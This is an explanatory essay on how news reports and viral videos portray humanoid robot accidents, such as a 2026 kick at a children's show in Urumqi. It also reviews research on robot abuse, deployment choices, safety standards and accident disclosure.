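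The robot was a wheeled machine that pointed with lit-up arms, so people can trust a faulty robot too much even if it doesn't look human. People might obey a humanoid more readily because it could beckon and look them in the eye, or less readily if they had just seen it trip.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) put people in a simulated emergency where a robot directed them one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. This would save lives if the robot knew about a blocked exit, but a convincing explanation from a lost robot would lead more people the wrong way.

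## How news reports and viral videos present humanoid robots

Many people have watched videos of a humanoid robot hurting someone, but few have seen it happen in person. The people who write the headlines often weren't there either. If these videos make people more afraid of humanoids, the cause could be the robot's shape, but it could also be the accident itself, the wording of the headline, or how often the video appears in people's feeds.

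### A kick on Children's Day

A report can add a lot to a few seconds of video, as it did with a clip from China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, reported that a humanoid kicked a boy on June 1, 2026, during Children's Day celebrations at a botanical garden in Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region. The robot, a Unitree G1 weighing a little over 30 kilograms, was performing kung fu moves in a blue clown wig.

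East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) has one of the plainer descriptions of the clip. Children and adults stand around the robot while music plays. The robot throws a few punches, turns in a circle and raises a leg, and its foot hits a boy nearby. He doubles over, and another child holds his shirt as he sinks to the ground. Some people laugh, and no adult seems to check on him right away. The robot then backs off slowly, which led The Blaze to infer that someone was probably controlling it.

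The clip doesn't show how badly the kick hurt the boy. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) cites a Shanghai Daily report that he wasn't seriously hurt and that his mother thought the staff were slow to respond. According to Kowal, the organisers said he didn't need to go to hospital. His parents went to the police, and TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) adds that critics faulted the attraction for not apologising.

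The parents also said staff had been operating the robot, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). Kowal thinks it was running a pre-programmed routine and the boy happened to be in the way. Both could be true if an operator started the routine. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* raises the question of who is liable for harm caused by autonomous robots, but if the parents are right, this robot was making few decisions of its own. None of these reports cites the robot's logs.

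It is even less clear what engineers said about the kick. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) has a line under its headline saying that engineers thought the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article doesn't name or quote an engineer. The whole article is comic, so the line is probably a joke, but someone scrolling past couldn't tell. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) cites unnamed experts who said that a kick this strong could cause a young child severe pain and might damage internal organs.

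Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. This is probably a mix-up, since 100 newtons is roughly what a 10-kilogram object weighs when it is sitting still. Prada quotes a different figure from the website Futurism, that the G1's joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque. Torque measures how strongly a joint twists, and the force at the foot also depends on the length of the leg. If the leg is 0.6 metres long, a torque of 100 newton-metres at the hip lets the foot push with a force of

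100 N·m ÷ 0.6 m ≈ 170 N

That is for a steady push. A swinging leg can hit much harder for an instant because it has already built up speed. For example, if 2 kilograms of leg moving at 5 metres per second stopped in a fiftieth of a second, the average force would be 500 newtons. These are illustrative figures, not measurements of the G1, but they suggest that a report can sound alarming and still understate the hazard.

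### What the verbs imply

The reports also describe the kick differently. TVB's headline calls it a "robot attack". The Hungarian report *Hasba rúgta a gyereket a kínai robot, ezzel pedig felrobbantotta az internetet* (Thurzó, 2026) calls it an unexpected attack, but also describes people blaming the developers. The Turkish report *Çin'de robot dehşeti* ("Robot horror in China"; Ulu, 2026) says the robot had gone out of control. The Polish report *Kuriozalny wypadek w Chinach. Kopnięcie robota znokautowało dziecko* (Tokarz, 2026) says the robot knocked the child out and then pretended that nothing had happened. A Reddit post embedded in Prada's article says the robot "goes rogue".

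Other reports describe an accident. In Life.ru's *Робот случайно ударил ребёнка во время шоу в Китае* (2026), the robot hits the child "accidentally", and Lim uses the same word. RT en Español calls the kick "brutal" in its headline and accidental in its first sentence. These examples show the range of wording but not how common each kind is.

| Wording | What it implies | How well it fits the kick in Urumqi |
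|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The robot chose to hurt the boy | Nothing in these reports supports it |
| Goes rogue, or out of control | The robot stopped following its instructions | Badly, if the kick was part of the routine |
| Malfunctions | Something in the robot failed | Uncertain, because it may have worked as programmed |
| Kicks | Its leg struck him, perhaps on purpose | Well, since the robot was performing kicks |
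| Accidentally hits | Nobody meant to hurt him | Well, but it leaves out who could have prevented it |

"Malfunctions" fits some other accidents better. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a register of AI incidents, uses the word for a humanoid that collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu. The magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) reports in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) that the robot, about 1.6 metres tall, suddenly left its planned path and moved towards the crowd, so something had apparently gone wrong with it.

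The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) reports that a dancing robot hit a child in the face and carried on with its routine, and attributes this to a malfunction. If the robot had no way to detect a child, continuing to dance was not a malfunction. Calling it one suggests that repairing the robot would solve the problem, when the problem may have been that people were standing too close.

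Every wording in the table presents the robot as the one acting. China Newsweek reports that the Urumqi show had no solid barriers and that many children were watching from close up, so a headline could instead say that staff let children stand within reach of a kicking robot. That headline would probably attract fewer readers, but they would learn who could have prevented the injury.

The human shape may make this harder, because it leads people to describe the robot with verbs they mostly use for deliberate acts. LatestLY paired the kick with a clip titled "Robot Slaps Kid in China". A slap is usually a punishment or an insult, but this robot's arm hit the child's face while swinging through a dance move. Reporters would be less likely to write that a factory robot had slapped someone.

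### A robot on wheels

A comparable accident involved a non-humanoid robot. Fortune (2016) reported that a Knightscope K5 ran over a 16-month-old boy at a mall in California. The K5 is the armless security robot that a drunk man attacked in a car park the following year. It weighed 300 pounds, more than four times as much as the G1, and could have done serious harm.

People say "kicked" about a person and "ran over" about a car, whose driver usually did it by accident. This fits the idea that a robot's shape influences the words reporters choose. But these are only two accidents, ten years apart, and they differ in other ways. The story about the kick had a clear video and involved a clown wig, while the story from the mall relied on the parents' account. A martial-arts kick is also more dramatic than anything a robot on wheels can do.

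Reporters can give a robot human motives even if it doesn't look human. Zwiezen (2026), in *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*, wrote that the G1 "wasn't holding back", as though it could have chosen to kick more gently. Two months earlier, Zwiezen had written a headline describing a food-delivery robot that took a human's job and then asked a man for help. Delivery robots that cross streets usually look like boxes on wheels, so this style seems to come more from the writer's sense of humour than from the robot's shape.

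The same doubt applies to Tangermann's (2026) headline, *Humanoid Robot Fights Back After Getting Shoved*. It implies that the robot had a motive, even though the source and circumstances of the footage are unclear, according to the summary below it.

### A crash and a glance

Even a violent robot failure can make people laugh. A video shows a humanoid practising for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. It sprints past the finish line without slowing down, hits a padded wall, stumbles backwards and falls, and sparks burst from its hip. Landymore (2026) treated the crash as slapstick in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*. Some viewers thought the clip was too funny to be real. Futurism could not confirm that it was genuine, though footage from several angles suggested it was.

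The report doesn't mention any injuries, so laughing was reasonable. But a heavy robot that runs at top speed and can't stop is more dangerous than one that glances sideways. In another clip from the training runs, a different humanoid also failed to stop and hit an electrical box. If a person had been standing in either robot's path, the same fault could have injured them badly.

In July 2023, nine robots took questions from reporters at a United Nations conference in Geneva. One reporter asked Ameca, a humanoid with an expressive face, whether it intended to rebel against its creator. Ameca's eyes rolled to one side before it answered, "My creator has been nothing but kind to me." Some viewers interpreted the eye movement as annoyance.

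Ameca's creator, Will Jackson, explained the robot's apparent side-eye in *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people* (Taylor, 2023). He said the language model behind Ameca, GPT-3, needed about two seconds to compose an answer. Ameca's makers had programmed it to look up and to the left during the wait so that people wouldn't think it had frozen. Ameca was positioned low at the conference, so it was still making eye contact when it looked up, and the look resembled a sneer.

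Jackson had a commercial interest in this explanation, since a robot that seemed resentful would be harder to sell. But anyone could check it by asking Ameca about the weather, which should produce the same glance if he is right. His company also advertises that Ameca can "strike an instant rapport with anybody", so it benefits when people respond to the robot's face as they would to a person's.

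A text chatbot with the same two-second delay often shows a row of dots, which people rarely take for contempt. The body seems to matter here, because people read the delay as an expression only when the machine had eyes. But the question mattered too, and the same glance might have looked thoughtful if the reporter had asked Ameca to name its favourite film.

### Volume, tone and effect

Ameca's glance and the sprinter's crash both attracted attention, but people could respond to the two stories differently. Researchers therefore have to separate the amount of coverage from its tone (how it presents the robot) and its effect on the people who see it. Within a week of the kick in Urumqi, outlets in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and the United States had covered it, a sign of heavy coverage, but the tone ranged from horror to amusement. Prada first laughed, then joked about a human-robot war in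 2053. Readers might have become more or less worried about robots.

Content analysis, in which people or software sort many texts by fixed rules, can measure the volume and tone of news coverage. For a study published in 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid online workers to read paragraphs about AI from the New York Times between 1986 and 2016 and judge how optimistic each one was and which hopes and concerns it raised. Coverage of AI increased sharply after 2009 and was more often optimistic than pessimistic, though fears about losing control of AI became more common.

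The study covered AI in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a human-like body. To do that, a researcher would need reports of similar accidents involving humanoids and other machines, and coders who judge the wording without knowing which kind of machine each report describes. The study also coded text but not pictures.

Pictures may matter because news sites often illustrate articles about software with humanoid robots. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, offers alternatives because it thinks such pictures give people the wrong idea of what AI is. Taylor's article about Ameca shows how easily robots and software can be treated as one subject. It has a photograph of a humanoid at the top and starts with a robot's glance, then moves on to job losses, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the worst case imagined by OpenAI's chief executive, "lights-out for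 all of us". Software could cause most of these harms without a body.

### What viewers make of robots on YouTube

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, measured how robot videos affect viewers. Each of 160 people watched one of five YouTube videos. Two showed Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics, and two showed Spot, the company's four-legged, dog-like robot. In one video of each robot, a person mistreated it, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The fifth video showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

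Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they associated robots with words such as "scary", "dangerous" and "aggressive". They also answered questions about AI that the researchers took from Fast and Horvitz's list of hopes and concerns.

| | Roomba | Spot | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort with robots (1 to 9) | 3.13 | 4.64 | 4.22 |
| Hopes for AI (1 to 7) | 4.85 | 5.49 | 5.31 |

Atlas, the humanoid, caused slightly less discomfort than Spot, although the researchers had expected it to cause the most. The videos of both robots made people significantly more uncomfortable than the Roomba video did, and also more hopeful about AI. A survey that measured only fear would have missed the increase in hope.

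The videos did not significantly change people's overall concerns about AI. On individual questions, people who watched either Boston Dynamics robot worried more about AI taking jobs than those who watched the Roomba. They also seemed to worry more about AI killing people or escaping human control, but both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

The study comes closest to isolating the effect of a human-like body by comparing the humanoid Atlas with Spot, and this comparison gives no sign that a human-like body makes viewers more uneasy. However, the two robots also did different things. Spot opened a door, which is surprising in something that looks like a dog, and Küster and colleagues think this may be why viewers considered Spot more conscious than Atlas when nobody was mistreating either robot.

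Viewers thought mistreating Atlas was more wrong than mistreating Spot, with average ratings of 3.13 and 3.91 on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). They also thought the mistreated Atlas deserved more compassion than the mistreated Spot. These results support the idea that a human-like body makes people, or at least onlookers, more protective of a robot. However, the difference in wrongness ratings was only just statistically significant, and it weakened when the researchers took viewers' gender into account.

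Only about 32 people watched each video. They answered the questions straight after watching, so the study can't show whether their unease lasted until the next day. It also had no group that watched no video, so the Roomba video may itself have changed people's attitudes.

### Can a headline change blame?

The wording of a report can change how much people blame someone for an event, even when they have seen it. As part of experiments published in 2010, the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky asked people about the 2004 Super Bowl incident in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Some people read that he tore her costume and others that the costume tore. The first group blamed him more and proposed a larger fine, even if they had also watched the video.

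A headline about a robot could have the same effect, but people already knew that Timberlake could intend to tear a costume, and they may not believe that a robot can intend anything. If they don't, they may read "attacks" as a figure of speech, and the word may have little effect. It could also shift blame from the operator to the robot, which would benefit the operator.

Experiments show that films can change how people respond to robots, though not always how much they fear them. The documentary in Yogeeswaran and colleagues' study could make robots seem more threatening. The AI warning in the Nao punishment experiment seemed to affect how some people treated the robot, but not how threatened they said they felt. A news report might also change how people act towards a robot without changing their answers in a poll.

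Neither experiment tested a news headline. To find out whether "attacks" has more effect when the robot is a humanoid, researchers would have to describe the same accident with each verb, once for a humanoid and once for a wheeled robot. If the verb mattered equally for both robots, the human shape would not be adding to its effect.

### Does the coverage exaggerate the risk?

Critics can argue that vivid coverage makes injuries from robots seem more common than they are. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone may see a clip of one robot's kick a dozen times, while few people share clips of shows where nothing goes wrong.

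Accidents may also become more common without the robots becoming more dangerous. China Newsweek cites an estimate that robot rentals in China were worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. If one show in 10,000 injured someone, an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 shows a year would raise the number of injuries from one to ten. Viewers would see ten times as many accidents, but the risk at each show would be the same.

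There seems to be no public count of either shows or injuries, so nobody can check this argument against the real injury rate. Without news coverage, people would know even less. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in the Chinese city of Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, a worse injury than any report attributes to the boy in Urumqi. But her case did not attract wide attention until August 2026.

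The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) reported in a follow-up, *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), that staff had been rehearsing the robot's routine and had misjudged the safe distance. A month after the accident, the museum announced that a humanoid exhibit was open to the public. The operating company later reached a settlement with the family but did not disclose the compensation, and the shows continued. A parent who visited in the spring would have had little chance of knowing about the accident, though this doesn't prove that anyone hid it.

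Companies also choose which videos of their robots to release, and they publish the most impressive successes. In October 2026, Unitree published a video of its new humanoid, the H2-X, kicking in a car door and lifting the front of a vehicle. A day later, at a demonstration in Hangzhou, the robot lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree had still not commented publicly three days after the demonstration, and buyers learned about the failure from footage circulating online. Such footage is no more typical than Unitree's own, because people share the most spectacular failures.

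Coverage can also prompt officials to act. TVB reported that Hong Kong's legislators were discussing possible rules for robots after several injuries. Experts quoted by China Newsweek want operators to report accidents, which would give the public better evidence of the risk than viral clips.

Critics and defenders of vivid coverage could both be right. People may overestimate how often humanoids hurt anyone and still learn from the coverage that many shows have no barriers. Calling an accident an attack is harder to defend, because it adds fear while drawing attention away from the cause. A parent who reads that a robot "went rogue" may decide never to go near one, or may just laugh. Reporting that the robot was performing kicks a step away from the children would help parents judge where not to let a child stand.

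## What the evidence means for deploying and describing humanoid robots

A shop or museum that wants a humanoid has to decide whether the job needs one, where to put it, and how it should react when people push it. It also has to decide what to tell visitors beforehand and after an accident. Researchers have run experiments on how a robot should react to mistreatment, but most advice on the other decisions comes from engineering, expert opinion or studies of other topics.

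### Does the job need a human-like body?

The practical case for a humanoid is that it can use stairs, shelves and tools made for people. Liu and colleagues add that people find it easier to predict movements that resemble their own. Developers can also train a humanoid on recordings of people doing everyday tasks, but little comparable data exists for most other robots.

The same body has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues note that a humanoid uses energy to balance even when idle, and that its shape leads people to expect human abilities. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering organisation IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. Nearly all current models have hard shells of metal, plastic or carbon fibre, and one that collapses could trap a toddler or a pet underneath.

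A deployer can choose some human features and leave out others.

| Feature | What it offers | What it costs | Plainer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs | Stairs and uneven ground | The robot can fall, and uses energy standing still | A wide wheeled base and a lift |
| Human-like hands | Use of human tools | Complexity, with less dexterity than a person | A gripper made for the job |
| A head that turns | People can see where it is looking | People may think it notices more than it does | Lights that show where it will move |
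| An expressive face | Livelier conversation | It can suggest feelings and understanding | A screen that shows its status |

A hotel with lifts and level floors gains little from a robot with legs. A robot with two arms on a wide wheeled base would have most of the same reach and be much less likely to fall. Legs are more useful in a house with stairs, though a fall would also do more harm there.

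A humanoid robot is sometimes a better choice than a plainer one. A household may have room for one general-purpose machine but not for a separate machine for each chore. Some people also want human features. The IEEE group drew on interviews with twelve people. Most thought a robot's function should determine its appearance, but interviewees also wanted a caregiving robot to look and move more like a person.

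Nobody seems to have compared how often a humanoid and a plainer robot injure people while doing the same job, or how often people attack each robot. The advice to use the plainest body that can do the job is reasonable, but it is therefore untested.

### Where to put it

Prather and Keller's group, using expert judgement rather than accident rates, considers a humanoid at a reception desk a modest physical risk. The group is much more worried about security patrols in crowds, outdoor deliveries, and robots that care for children or for elderly and disabled people.

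An operator can estimate how far away to keep visitors with a simple sum:

minimum distance = how far the robot can reach as it falls + how far it can travel before it stops

Suppose a robot can reach 2 metres when it falls with an arm stretched out, walks at half a metre per second and takes one second to stop. Visitors should stay at least 2.5 metres away. If the same robot runs at 3 metres per second, the distance is 5 metres, even if it still stops within a second. Tape on the floor won't stop a child or a robot, so a show with kicks or running needs a solid barrier.

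A place with enough room for a robot may still be unsuitable. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes driving two trash barrel robots around plazas in New York for 20 hours in total. When the team temporarily moved the robots to a triangular traffic island, people complained that the machines were dangerous. The island was open enough for the robots, but it had a subway entrance in the middle and pharmacies nearby, and the robots disrupted people's usual routes across it. Deployers could avoid this mistake by watching how people use a place for a few days before bringing in a robot.

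### How it should respond to blocking and hitting

Moving away from likely abuse has worked for a robot in a real shopping mall. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes an escape system for Robovie, the humanoid that children had kicked and punched. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The researchers therefore programmed the robot to estimate its risk of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person.

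Abuse became less common when the robot escaped, but escaping has side effects. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) points out that a robot has to interrupt its job to escape, so the children still disrupt its work. The rule that identifies children by height could also mistake a short adult or a wheelchair user for a child. And a heavy walking robot that flees into a crowd will have more people within reach if it falls.

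Nishiwaki and colleagues tested whether anger would work better. They had 23 children aged seven to nine take breaks in a room that Robovie was "patrolling". An adult working with the researchers showed each child how to block the robot, asked them to try, and then sat in a corner. Each child met the robot four times, and it wore a different hat and name tag each time. In one session it only asked the child to move. In the others it acted furious, quietly angry or scolding if the child kept blocking it. It sounded irritated after about 30 seconds of continuous blocking and showed full anger after about 48 seconds.

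Children blocked the furious robot 2.9 times on average, compared with 4.7 times for the robot that only asked. But the total time they spent blocking it did not fall significantly, and the other two kinds of anger had no significant effect. Thirteen children said they were curious about the robot's behaviour or amused by it, so the anger may have been a reward for some of them.

Nine of the children called the furious robot scary. A full-size humanoid that shouts and swings its arm could also frighten bystanders who have done nothing, or hit one of them. The researchers leave open whether robots should ever show anger at people. Also, unlike in a mall, an adult had encouraged the blocking in their experiment, and no other children were there to join in.

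Another approach is to get bystanders to help. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 48 people, who each did a memory task beside a man secretly working with the researchers. He kept making mistakes and took them out on Cozmo, a small toy robot. He first insulted it, then later shook it and knocked it over. Cozmo either ignored him, acted sad and later angry, or looked sad and then shut down for 15 seconds.

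Participants rated the man's verbal mistreatment of Cozmo at 6.63 out of 7 when the robot shut down, compared with 5.13 when it acted sad and angry and 5.06 when it ignored him. They also felt more distress when it shut down than when it acted sad and angry (5.71 against 4.46), but they did not intervene significantly more often. Almost everyone helped Cozmo whatever it did, and 45 of the 48 stood it back up, though nobody directly told the man to stop.

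It is also a risky response for a humanoid that needs power to stay upright. Such a robot would first have to sit, kneel or lock its joints. Kneeling would at least shorten any fall. Agility Robotics has built a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026).

Other robots can also prompt bystanders to help. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes a Yale University experiment in which each participant built block structures with three Cozmo robots and a researcher posing as a second participant. When one robot made mistakes, the researcher mistreated it, eventually throwing it across the table. The mistreated robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. The other two either did nothing or turned towards it and looked sad.

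People were more likely to step in when the other robots looked sad, but they did not report more empathy for the mistreated robot or see its treatment as more abusive. The researcher also said aloud that the other robots looked sad, and that remark alone may have prompted some people to speak up. A shop would need several robots to use this method, and nobody knows whether it would work on a group of teenagers.

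Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both Cozmo experiments, advises deployers to have a mistreated robot express sadness and shut down for a few seconds. She told IEEE Spectrum that shutting down was also effective in the Yale experiment. But the mistreated robot shut down whether or not the other robots looked sad, so that experiment can't show whether shutting down helped.

The evidence on what a robot should say is mixed. *Please Be Nice* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that empathetic replies in a simulated interaction quickly reduced people's tendency to bully a robot, although a person's disposition could override the effect. Nishiwaki and colleagues conclude from earlier work that neither appeals to pity nor polite words seem to work well.

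Neither Robovie nor the toy Cozmo walks on legs. Robovie could hurt a child if someone pushed it over, but a two-legged robot can also fall because it loses power or steps badly. The safest response for a full-size humanoid is probably to stop its task, keep its arms still, lower itself if there is room, and call an employee. Nobody appears to have tested these steps together.

### A trial with pushing, crowding and trick requests

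Ordinary safety tests can miss these problems because the participants cooperate. A volunteer who is asked to take a cup from a robot takes it, but visitors to a mall may grab the robot's arm, form a ring around it or tell it to chase a friend. In the Osaka study of the tabletop robot Sota, about three in ten groups were trying out the robot. Liu and colleagues count leaning on a humanoid, grabbing it for support and bumping into it as misuse that designers should foresee.

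Ordinary conditions can stop a robot from working properly even if it worked in the laboratory. Bu and colleagues had prepared for many failures, but they struggled to drive their robotic trash barrels in a straight line through the streets. Small stones lifted the driving wheels off the ground. In early tests, a robot that lost its connection kept following the last command, so the team added a timer that cut the motors after one second without a signal. Their field notes show that laboratory tests miss everyday problems, but they are only indirect evidence about mistreatment because they don't describe people shoving the robots or trying to trick them.

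A company's demonstration is even less informative, because it shows what a robot can do under ideal conditions. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit warns about homes with children, pets, clutter and changing light. He wants robot makers to collect data from every failure. His company could profit from that work, but the concern is still reasonable.

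A trial could include mistreatment safely by starting with dummies:

1. Attach the robot to an overhead safety line that tightens only when it falls. Push it from every side with a padded pole that measures force, while it stands, walks and performs its routine. Record which pushes topple it and where its arms and legs go.
2. Surround it with adult-sized and child-sized dummies, some of them on moving bases. Block its path, cover its cameras and cut its connection.
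3. Have testers give it trick requests, such as "kick that box", "follow her home" or an order that contradicts an employee's. Run the software with the motors off first, and log the movements it would have made.
4. Repeat the crowding with informed adult volunteers, but only if the robot never hit a dummy hard enough to injure a person. Keep the safety line attached, and run the robot at low speed.
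5. Open it to visitors at a quiet time, behind a solid barrier and with an employee beside it. Count the people who pass, the people who try to touch or trick it, and every fall or unexpected movement.

The volunteers should include groups, because one person's behaviour can encourage another's. In a pilot for the Yale experiment, a robot wrecked a structure that a participant had helped to build. The participant then mildly mistreated a robot after seeing the researcher do so.

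The trial also needs enough pushes. A robot that stays upright through 300 pushes could still fall about 1 per cent of the time. By a statistical rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after a run of trials without a failure is about 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95 per cent confidence. If 50 visitors a day pushed the robot in the same way, a 1 per cent rate would mean a fall every two days on average.

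A humanoid robot's stop control needs its own test. Bu and colleagues' trash barrel robots moved only while an operator held down a button, and releasing it stopped the motors at once. This is a good design for a barrel, which stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot that stops this way may collapse onto the person the operator was trying to protect.

No published study seems to have checked whether passing a trial like this predicts fewer accidents in public.

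### What standards and the law cover

No standard specific to humanoids yet requires such a trial in a shop or a park. The international standards body ISO is drafting one for robots that would become unstable without active control, but ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which is helping to draft the standard. That would put publication around mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the ISO standard as a European one.

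Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* describes the IEEE study group's report as a roadmap for later standards, so the report sets no requirements itself. A second IEEE effort, *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), or P7027, was approved in June and will cover robots that people deal with repeatedly in homes, schools and care.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is law and requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards* places the transition to the regulation in 2027.

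| | Robots among the public | Foreseeable misuse | Misleading appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Excluded | Covered | Not in its stated scope |
| IEEE study group report | Discussed | Discusses deliberate contact with robots | Treated as a safety concern |
| IEEE P7027 (in preparation) | Homes, schools and care | Not in its stated scope | Covered |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Not limited to factories | Covered | No specific rule |

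The ISO draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The draft therefore wouldn't cover a remotely driven humanoid in a mall. ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots outside industry, but Prather and Keller's group thinks existing standards don't deal adequately with machines that have to balance.

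The phrase "foreseeable misuse" is open to interpretation. Years of studies and videos show people shoving robots, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that shoving was unforeseeable. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a teenager persuading a robot to kick a friend.

The IEEE group treats appearance as a safety issue because people who overestimate a robot may not be careful enough around it. P7027 also covers design or language that inflates expectations or obscures who is accountable. But it is about lasting relationships, so it may not apply to a single show at a botanical garden.

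China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *从"各说各话"到"同尺可比"* (2026). They include a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, which the newspaper calls a safety red line.

A speed limit makes collisions gentler but does little about falls. A 60-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy of

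½ × 60 kg × (0.5 m/s)² = 7.5 joules

If the same robot is 1.8 metres tall and falls over, its centre of mass drops about 0.9 metres and it releases about 530 joules, roughly 70 times as much. The limit may not prevent a hard kick either, because a robot standing still can swing its leg quickly.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write the standards by 2028, including some on safety and ethics. A new international standard will set tests for walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026). A robot that passes these tests can climb stairs, but it may still be unsafe if a child pulls on its arm halfway up.

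*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on standards and on social and ethical questions.

### Telling people who controls the robot

Visitors can't judge a robot's abilities, or their own privacy, if they don't know that a person is controlling it. Bu and colleagues hid their operators so that people would assume the robotic trash barrels were autonomous. Bystanders sometimes started talking to the operators about the robots, and the operators could not claim ignorance without lying. After consulting their university's ethics office, the team decided to say that the robots were part of a university study and offer to answer further questions later. This avoided a lie, but people could still believe that the robots were driving themselves.

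A shop has no experimental reason to preserve that illusion, so it could put a sign on the robot that reads "An employee is controlling this robot and can see and hear you." If the robot usually runs on its own but an employee can take over, the sign should say so, and a light could show when one does. A robot performing a stored dance needs a different notice, because visitors may assume it will stop if they get in the way.

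A sign saying that a person controls the robot may not be enough. In the study where an experimenter put Robovie in a closet, most children rejected the correct suggestion that a person was controlling it. Seating the operator where visitors can see them might help, but it could also spoil a show or expose the operator to harassment. Nobody seems to have tested how it affects people's behaviour. Visitors might become kinder once they know a person is listening, or they might start testing the operator instead of the robot.

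### Claims about understanding and feeling

The IEEE group's survey about humanoids collected fifty responses from experts and laypeople. The most common view was that a human-like appearance makes people overestimate a robot's abilities, including how much it senses, and how safe it is to stand nearby. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how close people actually stand, but the concern is specific enough to act on.

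A deployer can describe what the robot does instead of what it supposedly understands. "It can answer questions about this shop" is more useful than "It understands you", and a parent who reads "It can't detect people behind it" knows not to let a child stand there. Experiments with the chatbot Jamie showed that a warning beforehand can lower people's expectations, but no one has tested whether it also makes them keep their distance from a robot.

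Reporters will attribute feelings to robots if nobody offers a plainer explanation. Tangermann's article describes Agility's kneeling robot as cowering in fear. Agility could caption such a video with something like "The robot lowers itself when someone comes close" and give the engineering reason.

Describing a robot honestly can conflict with discouraging abuse. Looking sad or saying it is getting angry may protect a robot, but it also suggests feelings that the maker has no good evidence the robot has. The robot could instead say, "Please don't push me. I could fall and hurt someone," which gives people a true reason to stop. This might work less well than anger, since the children in Nishiwaki and colleagues' experiment blocked the robot most often when it only asked them to move.

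### What to say after an accident

After an accident, people need to know what caused it, who or what was controlling the robot, and what harm it did. An operator might publish a statement like this invented one:

> At 2.10 p.m. on Saturday, our robot's right foot hit a six-year-old boy in the stomach. A doctor found bruising but no other injury. The robot was performing a stored routine that an employee had started, and it had no way to detect him. He was standing one metre away because we had not put up a barrier. We have stopped the shows and saved the robot's records. We do not yet know why our employee did not stop the routine sooner, and we will publish what we learn by July 1.

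In this example, the robot did what it was programmed to do, so the shorter description "the robot malfunctioned" would be false.

An operator that does not know the cause on the first day can still report the injury and the control mode, say that the cause is unknown, and give a date for an update. The family has a fair claim to this information, and other operators need it to prevent the same accident, even though the operator's lawyers may object that a full statement could help the family sue.

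Nobody seems to have tested how such statements affect people's trust in humanoids or how they assign blame for an accident. The experiments on apologies involved slow service, so they are a poor guide to what an injured child's parents want to hear. An apology also doesn't replace an explanation of what caused the accident.

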